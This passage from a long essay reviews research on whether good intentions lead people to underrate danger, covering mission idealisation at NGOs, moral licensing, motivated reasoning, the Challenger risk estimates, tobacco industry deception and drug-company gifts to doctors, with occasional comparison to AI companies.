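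In 2025, de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein published a survey scale that measures the strength of the "halo", meaning how much staff idealise their NGO's mission, values and people. They found that staff with a stronger halo reported more unethical behaviour, and this held for all three parts of the scale. The survey goes further than the interviews because the researchers could use it to compare staff with stronger and weaker halos.

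But the survey relies on what people say about themselves and their workplaces. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which can make unrelated answers look connected. Self-reports could also understate the link, since someone who idealises her colleagues may not notice what they do wrong. Nor can a correlation show whether staff break rules because they idealise the cause, or come to idealise it to justify having broken them.

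### Staff who believe in the work

In *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, Ong and colleagues suggest that an employer's good works affect employees differently depending on what their job means to them. Someone who finds the work meaningful should show moral consistency and do more good, while someone who works mainly for the money may feel that the employer has already done enough good for both of them.

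They first surveyed 152 working adults about how socially responsible their employers were and whether they saw their work as a calling. They also asked how many hours people had volunteered in the past year, and how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to charity. People at more responsible organisations tended to give more time and money if they had a strong sense of calling, and less if they had a weak one.

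People who already like helping others may choose responsible employers, so Ong and colleagues followed this with an experiment on 240 Mechanical Turk workers. Some read about Amazon's environmental and charitable work, and others about its commercial success. Separately, some read a story by a researcher whose discoveries had depended on workers like them, and others read one by a worker who had earned extra income and learned new skills.

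| Story about the work | Average donation after reading about Amazon's good works | Average donation after reading about its commercial success |
|---|---|---|
| How it helped a researcher | $16.29 | $11.26 |
| How it helped a worker | $11.40 | $13.83 |

The two stories clearly changed how people responded to Amazon's good works, but the evidence is stronger for consistency than for licensing. The $5.03 increase in the first row was statistically significant, while the $2.43 fall in the second could easily be chance. Across the survey and the experiment, Ong and colleagues tested four times for licensing among people who found less meaning in their work. All four results leaned towards licensing, but none reached the usual threshold for significance. A third study, of 215 employees and their supervisors, found the same overall pattern in how helpful employees were at work.

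In related research described by Chicago Booth, Sam Yam and colleagues studied people who go out of their way to help at work. Those who did so under pressure from their employer felt more entitled afterwards and were more likely to misbehave, for example by taking something from the office. Those who helped because they wanted to did not feel more entitled. As in Ong's research, people who do good for their own reasons seem less prone to licensing.

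This predicts that mission-driven staff, whether at a charity or an AI company, will be more generous. Any licensing should appear mainly among colleagues who are there for the salary or the career. But Ong and colleagues measured helping and giving, not caution, so their results don't show that committed staff will be more careful. An engineer who believes that her pump software will save lives can act consistently with that belief by working all weekend to launch it sooner. She may also trust equally devoted colleagues too much to check their work. The research on meaningful work and the research on the mission halo could therefore both be right, and staff who give more to charity could also be worse at supervising one another.

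Mission-driven organisations attract different people from ordinary ones, so a difference in their safety records could come from the mission or from the kind of people who apply. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real data-collection firm and varied how they described the work to people who enquired about it. According to Chicago Booth, mentioning that the work would help disadvantaged children attracted 26% more interest, and the people hired that way worked faster and for longer. Researchers could separate the effect of the mission from the effect of who applies by hiring everyone through the same advertisement, telling only some of them about the mission afterwards, and giving all of them the same chance to check or skip a safety test.

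## How do good intentions distort the way people weigh evidence of risk?

Research on motivated reasoning is more relevant to how people judge danger than experiments on moral licensing are, because it compares how people who want different answers interpret the same evidence.

In one experiment, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so would suffer most if the claim were true, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

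In a later experiment, Kunda and B. R. Sherman had people read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease progress, and others read that it hindered the disease. Heavy caffeine consumers were harder to persuade of the first result, and light consumers were harder to persuade of the second. The people who disliked the result named fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound. But they still noticed which parts of the study were stronger than others, so they hadn't simply refused to think about it.

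This fits Kunda's view that people need a respectable case for what they want to believe. An experiment she describes also fits it. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side criticised the study it disagreed with, for instance because the sample was too small, and the two sides ended up further apart than before. However, Lord and his colleagues had supplied the criticisms. When people had read only one study and hadn't yet seen criticisms of it, both sides moved towards its conclusion.

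An engineer who dislikes a test result can usually think of a respectable reason to doubt it, because simulators leave things out, sensors fail, and testers make mistakes. Expertise might make this easier. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that people's wishes can influence slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes affected too.

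### How small discounts add up

Suppose the engineer from the drug-pump example thinks there is a 10% chance that her software has a dangerous fault. She then receives two warnings and two reassurances. Each warning is three times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Each reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

To update her estimate, she converts it to odds and multiplies by each ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The two warnings together multiply this by 9 and the two reassurances together divide it by 9, so she should end up back at 10%.

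Suppose she finds a reason to halve the weight of each warning, treating its likelihood ratio as 1.5 instead of 3, but accepts the reassurances in full. The warnings together then multiply the odds by only 2.25, and she ends up with odds of 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7%.

| After reading | Fair weighing | Warnings discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| First warning | 25% | 14% |
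| Second warning | 50% | 20% |
| First reassurance | 25% | 7.7% |
| Second reassurance | 10% | 2.7% |

If four more reports like these arrived and she treated them the same way, her estimate would fall to 0.7%, even though the evidence as a whole would still be balanced.

Discounting a warning can be reasonable. The simulator may be unreliable, in which case 1.5 could be the right ratio. But if the reassurances came from the same simulator, she should discount them too, which would bring her back to 10%. A colleague who checked only her reasons for doubting the warnings might find them sound and miss the error. To catch it, the colleague would also need to check whether she had been as skeptical of the reassurances.

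### Giving people a side

Heavy coffee drinkers may differ from other people in many ways. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by assigning people to sides at random. Participants read the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to negotiate a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy.

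When participants knew their roles before they read the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. In the first case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

This is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge that the facts or the fair outcome favour oneself. Both groups had the same papers and the same money at stake, so the difference in timing suggests that much of the bias arises while people are taking in the evidence. Uri Gneezy and colleagues found something similar in *Bribing the Self* (2020). People advising others on investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid them a commission if they learned about the commission before judging the investments.

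People stood to gain money in both experiments, so the results are evidence about conflicts of interest rather than good intentions. They do suggest that it matters whether someone takes a side before seeing the evidence. An engineer who has spent three years telling hospitals that her software will save lives has already taken a side when she reads the failure reports.

### Liking a technology

People can also underrate a danger just because they like the thing that causes it. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology was very beneficial tended to judge it less risky, though they learned nothing new about its risks. In another experiment, people who had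 to answer quickly were more likely to rate a technology as either beneficial and safe or useless and dangerous.

Finucane and colleagues explain this with the affect heuristic, in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of working out each answer separately. In 2022, Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment on information in two larger studies. They found the same overall pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

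The exception doesn't help the engineer much, because she hears all day about how useful the pump will be. Unlike motivated reasoning, this effect doesn't require her to want the pump to be safe. If she likes the pump and relies on that feeling when someone asks about the danger, she could underestimate the risk without ever disputing a test result.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Of those who could see both amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

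Other participants saw only their own payment, $6 or $5. The stranger's payments were hidden, and taking the $6 was equally likely to hurt or help the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among those whose interests actually conflicted with the stranger's, only about 38% chose the equal split.

The finding that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others has held up better than most of the research on moral licensing. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled experiments on this with 6,531 participants. Across them, 40% of people avoided the information, and people acted generously 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they were told.

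Psychologists call this wilful ignorance when people avoid the information to keep an excuse. But some people may not click because they are in a hurry or aren't curious. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), with 6,421 participants. They compared the usual game with versions in which not knowing couldn't protect anyone's self-image. People avoided information more when their self-image was at stake, but the difference was much smaller than earlier research suggests.

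An engineer who skips a test may therefore be protecting her view of herself as someone who wouldn't launch a dangerous pump, or she may just be busy. The test also costs money and delays the launch, so she has better excuses than people who only had to click a button.

### Credit for meaning well

The engineer's good intentions could make it harder for her to suspect these biases in herself, even if they are common, because people seem to count their own intentions as evidence of what they are like.

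*Actions, intentions, and trait assessment* (Kruger and Gilovich, 2004) reports five studies in which people gave themselves more credit for their intentions than they gave others, and so rated themselves more favourably. In one of these, described in *Intentions in Teasing* (Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, 2006), participants held a hand in painfully cold water, and the longer they kept it there, the more money a charity received. Both the participants and observers who watched them on video thought the participants had meant to last longer than they did. But participants judged their own altruism mainly by how long they had intended to last, while observers judged it by how long they actually lasted.

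Comparing themselves directly with somebody else may make people less likely to trust their own motives more than the other person's. *People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) found that this difference in skepticism disappeared when people judged themselves and another person side by side.

Judging bias by looking for bad intentions would miss most biases, because they work without anyone intending them. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people saw biases much more in others than in themselves. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, think this happens because people look inward for signs of their own bias, find none, and conclude they are objective, but judge others by their behavior.

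*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes an experiment in which people took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The experimenters told all of them that they had done badly, then asked how valid the test was and whether their score might have biased their answer. Observers saw more bias in test-takers who criticised the test more harshly (a correlation of 0.48). When test-takers judged their own bias, they mostly ignored how harsh they had been (0.17, which could be chance). Some observers also heard recordings of test-takers thinking aloud, but this didn't change how biased they thought the test-takers were. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had said anything to suggest that they knew they might be biased.

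Pronin also describes an experiment in which students at an elite American university read about a plan to make it harder for people from the north-east to get in. The questionnaire was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some of the students that other people had found the colour irritating. Students from the north-east thought they were less biased if they could blame their annoyance on the paper. They seemed to treat annoyance as a sign of bias, and stopped looking for bias once they had another explanation for the annoyance. An engineer who wants to help patients may feel no discomfort as she explains away a failure, so she would not detect her bias by checking for discomfort.

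The bias blind spot is well established, but its cause is less certain. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it in two experiments with a total of 1,057 people. In the second, 404 people rated themselves as less biased than others, with an average difference of *d* = 0.40. But when they explained how they had reached their answers, they reported relying less on introspection than on how people generally behave, even when judging themselves. Those who relied on introspection more for themselves than for others had only slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.11), and this link was not significant after controlling for cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

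Mandel and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the questions create much of the effect. In a typical study, researchers tell participants that a bias is common and then ask how strongly the average person shows it. Participants can sensibly answer "quite strongly", but they have been told nothing about how biased they are themselves. This explanation works less well for the social-intelligence test, where observers had evidence of a particular person's behaviour.

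It is also unclear whether people who think they are objective judge evidence any worse. Mandel and colleagues measured six biases and found that people with larger blind spots were generally no more biased than others, and were less biased on one of the six, the halo effect. But Pronin cites an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen in which people who were especially confident in their objectivity were also especially likely to discriminate against women applying to be police chief. These findings suggest that an engineer's confidence in her own fairness is poor evidence that she is being fair, but they don't show that the confidence makes her less fair.

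### Promising to stop later

Someone building a risky technology may accept that the danger is hard to judge now and promise to stop if it later looks too great. Even a sincere promise can be a poor guide to what the person will do.

*On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes an experiment in which people predicted how likely they were to complete an online survey for a student's research. Some read that their help was crucial to the project, and others that it would merely be useful. Those who thought it crucial had stronger intentions and predicted that they were more likely to take part, but this made little difference to how many did. A reminder just before the survey opened barely changed people's predictions but had a large effect on whether they took part.

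Poon and colleagues then asked whether people simply forget about obstacles. They asked shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. Some shoppers had to consider what might get in the way before making their prediction, and others afterwards. The researchers collected predictions from 211 shoppers and later learned from 130 of them what had happened. In a second study, 314 people made predictions by telephone about projects they hadn't started, and 266 of them answered the follow-up.

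Across the studies, getting people to think about obstacles first didn't stop them from basing their predictions too heavily on how much they wanted to do something at the time, even though they could see that things might get in the way.

If a company's leaders promise to halt a product once it looks dangerous, the same mistake would lead them to rely too much on how strongly they mean it today. When the time comes, they may face a competitor about to launch, investors who expect revenue and a test result that experts disagree about. They would also give up far more by stopping a product than a shopper does by putting off painting a room. But a public promise could be easier to keep than a private plan, because other people can complain when the company breaks it. The experiments don't settle which of these differences matters more.

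Another difficulty is that someone has to decide whether the danger has arrived. Suppose the engineer with the four reports had promised to stop when the chance of a dangerous fault reached 25%. If she weighed the evidence fairly, she would stop after the first warning. But if she discounted the warnings, her estimate would never rise above 20%, and she would carry on, sincerely believing she had kept her promise.

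### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he described how people at NASA had judged the shuttle's reliability.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

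Experience with rockets pointed to a much higher risk. Feynman reported that solid-fuel rockets of all kinds had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Those figures included early models, and Feynman thought a mature rocket built with great care might get down to 1 in 100. By the time NASA retired the shuttle fleet in 2011, two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimates were far closer.

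The appendix also shows how people can turn a warning into a reassurance. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. On one, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA took this to mean there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood it well enough to say it would stop at a third next time.

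This looks like motivated reasoning, but the gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates doesn't prove it. Managers had to defend the programme to Congress and keep to a launch schedule, while engineers had to make the parts work. Engineers also knew more about the parts, and their worries may not have reached the top. Feynman was unsure whether managers had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or believed their figures because they weren't listening to engineers. If they were exaggerating, the figure of 1 in 100,000 wasn't anyone's honest estimate.

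The engineers presumably cared about space travel and the astronauts at least as much as the managers did, yet they gave more realistic estimates of the risk. If good intentions lowered people's estimates at NASA, they must have combined with something else that differed between the two groups. To find out which difference mattered, one would have to assign people at random to be managers or engineers, as Babcock and colleagues did with their motorcyclists and drivers.

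### Are people biased, or did they start with different beliefs?

Two people can read the same evidence differently without either being biased. Someone whose bathroom scale shows a gain of 20 kilograms overnight should suspect the scale. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a thousand clean tests has good reason to suspect the simulator when it suddenly reports a failure. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern et al., 2014) shows that people who start with different beliefs can even move further apart after seeing the same evidence, even when both reason correctly.

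Kunda accepts that this is a problem for much of the research she reviews. For example, smokers in the 1960s were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may not have wanted to believe it, but they may also have already thought smoking was fairly safe. The caffeine experiment helps to rule out an explanation based on earlier beliefs because it included men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as the women but had no reason to worry. Kunda notes that the few researchers who tried to control for earlier beliefs got much the same results as those who didn't.

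A better way to test whether motives distort judgment is to change what people want without changing what they know. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) did this in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, which reports three studies of people's theories about what makes someone successful. People tended to describe success in self-flattering ways only when the experimenters had threatened their self-esteem. Babcock and colleagues also assigned roles at random, so the two sides had no reason to start with different beliefs.

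In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler found a way to test people who do start with different beliefs. He asked Americans factual questions on political subjects such as crime and immigration. For each question, they gave a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to judge which.

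People considered the answer equally likely to be on either side, so the message should have given them no information about its source. Yet they trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics. Their earlier beliefs can't explain this, because the question was built around those beliefs.

Other experiments have found less wishful thinking. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared how people updated their beliefs when the answer reflected on their abilities, when it affected their earnings, and when it didn't matter to them. People departed from the correct calculation in much the same way in all three cases. Some of what looks like wishful thinking may therefore be ordinary difficulty with probabilities.

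Thaler also tested whether people are too quick to believe good news about the world, such as higher cancer survival or lower infant mortality. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* reports no such effect, and the experiments were large enough to rule out one even a third as big as the effects for politics or self-image. This suggests that hoping for a good outcome is not enough to distort how well-meaning people read the evidence. The engineer's concern for patients may do little harm by itself. The threat to her self-image may be the greater danger, because a faulty pump would mean that she, the person who fought for the alarm, had spent three years building something that hurts people. If so, she would judge the test results for a rival's life-saving pump more fairly than those for her own, even though she hopes that both are safe.

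## What did people in the tobacco industry believe about the harm they caused?

The heads of American cigarette companies had strong reasons to doubt the evidence against smoking as it mounted in the early 1950s. Lawsuits and leaks have since made a huge number of the companies' internal documents public, so researchers can compare what people said in private with what they told smokers.

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the evidence back to 1939, when the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published on the link between smoking and lung cancer. A landmark study confirmed the link in 1950. In late 1953, researchers reported that mice developed tumours after cigarette tar was painted on their skin.

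The presidents of five cigarette companies met that year and hired a public relations firm. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) quotes the firm's planning memo. The companies had agreed not to claim that a filter, or anything else, made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". This doesn't prove that they believed smoking caused cancer, because someone who thought the scare was baseless would also want to avoid spreading it.

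On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the United States. They promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said that cigarettes were not harmful, that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and that more research was needed. To fund this research, they set up a committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

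For more than forty years, the companies called it an "open question" whether smoking caused disease. Meanwhile, people inside them acknowledged that it did, according to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the trial evidence. The council and its sister organisation also funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits.

### Why low-tar cigarettes were no safer

The companies marketed filters and low-tar brands to smokers who worried about their health or were thinking of quitting. The tar ratings came from machines that took standard puffs. Many low-tar cigarettes got low ratings because tiny holes in the filter let in air that diluted the smoke.

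People smoke for nicotine, and they compensate when a cigarette gives them less. They puff more often, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers or lips, or smoke more cigarettes.

Suppose a regular cigarette delivers 1 mg of nicotine and 12 mg of tar, and a low-tar one delivers half of each when tested by machine. Someone who smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day takes in 20 mg of nicotine and 240 mg of tar. If he switches to the low-tar brand and draws twice as much smoke from each cigarette to get his usual nicotine, he still takes in 240 mg of tar.

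Tobacco companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to make smokers healthier. For some time they understood compensation, smokers' tendency to draw more from weaker cigarettes, better than regulators and public health experts did. Freedman reported in The Wall Street Journal that a 1974 Philip Morris document said people generally got more from cigarettes than machine tests indicated, especially from diluted ones. But the document recommended keeping the government's test because "It gives low ratings." A company spokesman later defended the test as a way to compare brands. Someone could honestly hold that view, but the 1974 document gave a different reason.

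Whoever wrote that document had not underestimated the risk. The failure was in what the company did with an accurate estimate.

### What the court found

The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler heard nine months of evidence, including 84 witnesses who testified in person and almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 she ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived" the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She found that they had falsely denied, among other things, that smoking caused disease, that nicotine was addictive and that secondhand smoke was harmful. UPI (2006) quotes her as saying they had "known many of these facts for at least 50 years or more".

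The appeals court upheld most of her decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

But Kessler's ruling was about companies, and a company can be guilty of fraud even if some of its employees didn't lie. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that nobody had alleged that any individual said something they believed to be false. Altria (2010), the parent of Philip Morris, argued that the courts had not found that any particular person intended to defraud. In their earlier *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the companies had objected that Kessler relied on "collective knowledge" by adding together what different employees knew.

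The companies had an interest in making this argument, and it failed, but it matters for judging what people believed. If a chemist knows that smokers compensate for lower tar by inhaling more smoke, and a press officer who has never met the chemist tells reporters that low-tar brands are safer, the company has misled the public although neither of them has lied.

This seems unlikely to explain what happened at the top. Company executives sat on the boards of the organisations that ran both the research and the publicity, and stayed in close contact with them. They also worried that their own research on secondhand smoke would give unfavourable results, so they set up a separate centre to fund it that would look independent. People who were confident that the smoke was harmless would have had less reason to worry. Deceit therefore better explains the companies' main public denials.

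### How people excused the harm

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement lists eight mechanisms people use to avoid blaming themselves. It covers liars as well as people who believe what they say, since both may want to avoid self-blame. Several of the examples below come from *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2012), a study of internal documents from British American Tobacco (BAT).

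| Mechanism | How it works | Example from tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | BAT said it was protecting adults' right to choose |
| Euphemistic language | Mild words hide the harm | The 1953 planners wrote "you-know-what" |
| Advantageous comparison | Something else is as bad or worse | BAT staff pointed to the drinks and car industries |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority allowed it | BAT staff stressed that cigarettes were legal |
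| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people share the blame that nobody feels it | BAT made underage smoking a matter for "society as a whole" |
| Distorting the consequences | The harm is small or unproven | The companies called the cancer link an open question |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than fully human | No clear example in the BAT study |
| Blaming the victim | The victims brought it on themselves | Companies told sick smokers who sued that they had known the risks |

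White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for these mechanisms in four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and those that expose workers to silica dust, which scars the lungs. They used internal documents and public statements about the industries' research. Many of the tobacco documents came from an online archive at the University of California, San Francisco. Two historians, David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, had collected the original documents from the other industries for their own work. White and colleagues labelled the mechanisms they found in this material and reported that each industry used all but one of them.

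The finding is less striking than it sounds, because an industry needs only one example of a mechanism to count as having used it. If 5% of documents contained wording that fitted a mechanism, a researcher who read 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A falsely accused company would also dispute the harm, point to the good its product does and criticise its accusers. To show that such language is a sign of wrongdoing, researchers would need to code documents from comparable companies whose products turned out to be safe.

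The surviving documents are not a random sample either. According to the New York Review of Books, a man named Williams secretly copied several thousand pages from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson because what he read outraged him. He sent them to an anti-tobacco activist, whose university library put them online. Someone copying documents for that reason will probably choose the worst ones. But some of the worst may also be missing, because the court found before Kessler's trial that eleven senior Philip Morris executives had broken an order to preserve documents.

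Even a perfect sample would show what people wrote rather than what they believed. Dahl and Waltzer (2018) argue in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* that people who break one moral principle may sincerely think another matters more, as when someone lies to save a life. A BAT manager who believed that adults should be free to smoke might have had no guilt to ease. But that belief would not justify misleading smokers about the danger, because they need to know about it to choose freely.

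There is less sign of moral licensing. Fooks and colleagues start from an older list of excuses compiled by sociologists. In one of these, the "metaphor of the ledger", people set their good deeds against the harm they do, which is close to the idea of moral credits. Fooks and colleagues classify about 30 passages from BAT's statement of its social responsibilities and put none of them under the ledger. In most of the passages, BAT appeals to rights, questions other people's reasonableness or plays down the evidence. People may use the ledger privately but avoid it in public, so its absence here is only weak evidence against licensing.

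### Who might have believed it?

Fooks and colleagues also drew on 12 confidential interviews with senior staff at BAT's head office, which are better evidence of private belief. A market research firm conducted them in December 1996 to help BAT improve its communications. The staff resented the public debate and thought people had come to mistake opinions about smoking for facts. One compared smoking to dressmaking because no country had outlawed it. Many wanted BAT to do more to protect its image, partly because the friends and families of dead smokers criticized them outside work.

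Motivated reasoning plausibly explains their doubts about the evidence. By then, 32 years had passed since the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, so they almost certainly knew the case against cigarettes, and accepting it would have meant thinking badly of their own careers. Their complaints about unfairness, however, were about blame rather than risk. Someone can believe that smoking kills and still think it unfair to ban advertisements for a legal product.

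At least one interviewee sounds more calculating, and thought BAT had a "much better chance of being able to manage the situation" in developing countries, where people knew less about tobacco and health. The interviews also covered only 12 people, who were talking to a firm their employer had hired. Any colleagues who found the work unbearable had presumably already left.

BAT's public affairs staff later built similar excuses into a story in which emotional extremists were persecuting a reasonable company, and used it in strategy documents. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) extends Bandura's theory to organisations to try to explain how they can foster unethical behaviour. If a company already has a story like this, new employees can adopt it without inventing their own excuses, which could make it easier for them to believe it sincerely.

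Executives' testimony under oath is weaker evidence of what they believed. In 1993, a Miami lawyer questioned several of them about the 50,000 studies that had linked smoking to illness. The Roanoke Times reports that none admitted the link, but one burst into tears when the lawyer asked if denying it was like denying the Holocaust. An executive might cry at that question whether they believed the denials or were ashamed of them.

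The following year, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive (Schwartz, 1999, *Reengineering the Cigarette*). A grand jury later investigated whether executives had lied in that testimony, according to Multinational Monitor. It is hard to prove that someone doesn't hold a belief they claim to hold, and prosecutors never charged any of the seven with perjury.

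In March 1997 Liggett, a smaller tobacco company, admitted that smoking was addictive and could cause cancer. The next month, leaders of four of its rivals swore that smoking could not kill, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Executives Swear Cigarettes Are Not Deadly* (1997). All five companies had access to the same published studies, but Liggett had begun cooperating with state governments that were suing the industry, while its rivals were still defending themselves. The executives' statements seem to have depended more on their legal position than on the science. That looks like deceit, although executives whose company is threatened by a lawsuit also have a powerful motive to believe their own defence.

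The people most likely to have meant well were those who tried to make cigarettes safer. Schwartz reports that William Farone, once a top scientist at Philip Morris, still argued in 1999 that safer cigarettes were the way to end the fight over tobacco. Outsiders had shared that hope. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, which compares the sugar and tobacco industries, reports that around 1970 the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help it plan a less hazardous cigarette, assuming that they wanted one. Even Washington Monthly's *The Cigarette Scandal* (1976) listed low-tar brands among the ways women smokers were protecting themselves. Kessler found that the government had failed to prove one of its charges, that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell feasible, less hazardous designs.

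A cancer institute and a critical magazine believed in low-tar cigarettes, so a company engineer who designed filters might have believed in them too if he had not seen the research on compensation. Self-deception is a better explanation than a lack of evidence if he saw that research and found reasons to dismiss it.

### How far the comparison goes

The people who ran tobacco companies mostly seem to have known that smoking was dangerous and denied it, so tobacco is a poor example of good intentions leading people to underrate a danger. Anyone who accuses another company of behaving like the tobacco industry should therefore show that people there privately thought the risk was higher than they said in public. Pointing to the company's promise to put safety first is not enough, since honest people and liars both make such promises. Anthropic's chief executive publicly gives a high estimate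 of the risk of catastrophe from AI, so to be deceiving the public about that risk as the tobacco companies did, he would have to privately think it is even higher.

Tobacco companies were already selling cigarettes when the evidence against them mounted, and they began to talk about protecting health and freedom once they had profits to defend. By contrast, people who join a company because they hope to prevent a disaster start with a moral purpose. They may be more careful than tobacco executives were, or more reluctant to admit that the work itself is dangerous, but we can't determine which from the tobacco documents.

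The amount of lying in the tobacco industry does not mean that self-deception is rare elsewhere. By the 1990s tobacco executives had thousands of studies to explain away, while people building a new technology may have only a few ambiguous test results. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning suggests that weak evidence is much easier to explain away. The closest parallel to these people in tobacco is probably an engineer in the 1960s who worked on filters because he wanted fewer smokers to die, and who trusted the ratings from smoking machines without checking how people smoked.

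## How did drug makers and doctors judge the harm their products did?

Drug companies give doctors meals, stationery and equipment, and gifts like these can influence what doctors prescribe. Many doctors who know this accept the gifts anyway. A common excuse is that they have earned a few perks after years of long hours, low pay and debt.

Sah and Loewenstein, in *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), tested whether doctors find gifts more acceptable when they think of their own hardships as a justification. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing moral licensing in professionals whose decisions can hurt people. They recruited 301 American doctors in training for what they called a survey of quality of life and values, and randomly assigned them to three groups. A control group of 60 answered questions about gifts straight away. Another 120 first answered questions about their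 working hours, sleep, salary and debts. The remaining 121 answered those questions too, then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justified accepting gifts.

In the control group, 21.7% of doctors found gifts acceptable, compared with 47.5% of those reminded of their sacrifices and 60.3% of those who also read the justification. The average ratings rose less sharply, from 2.86 on a five-point scale to 3.13 and then 3.44.

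Most of the doctors rejected the justification. Only 37.5% agreed with it, even though Sah and Loewenstein counted neutral answers as agreement. Yet reading it seemed to have more effect on those who rejected it than on those who accepted it, which suggests that an excuse can influence people who think it is a bad one. Part of this difference may have arisen because doctors who accepted the justification rated gifts highly in all three groups, so their ratings had less room to rise. Reading it early also persuaded some doctors (47.1% agreed, compared with about 31% in the other groups), so those who still rejected it may have differed from those who rejected it in the other groups.

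This was probably not moral licensing. The questions reminded the doctors of what they had gone without, not of patients they had helped, and people can feel owed something for their sacrifices without feeling virtuous. Entitlement therefore explains the effect of the reminders better, and rationalisation explains the effect of the suggested excuse. Some doctors may have thought of their sacrifices as service to patients, which would bring the experiment closer to moral credits. Researchers could test this by reminding some doctors of patients they had helped and others of hardships unrelated to medicine.

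The doctors also only gave their opinions of gifts. None of them had to turn one down or judge whether a drug was safe. The experiment shows how a well-meaning doctor might get into a conflict of interest, but it did not test how that conflict would affect her judgement.

### The warning about Vioxx

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause dangerous stomach bleeding. Vioxx, which the American company Merck began selling in 1999, relieved arthritis pain and was gentler on the stomach. More than 80 million people took it, and it earned Merck over $2.5 billion a year.

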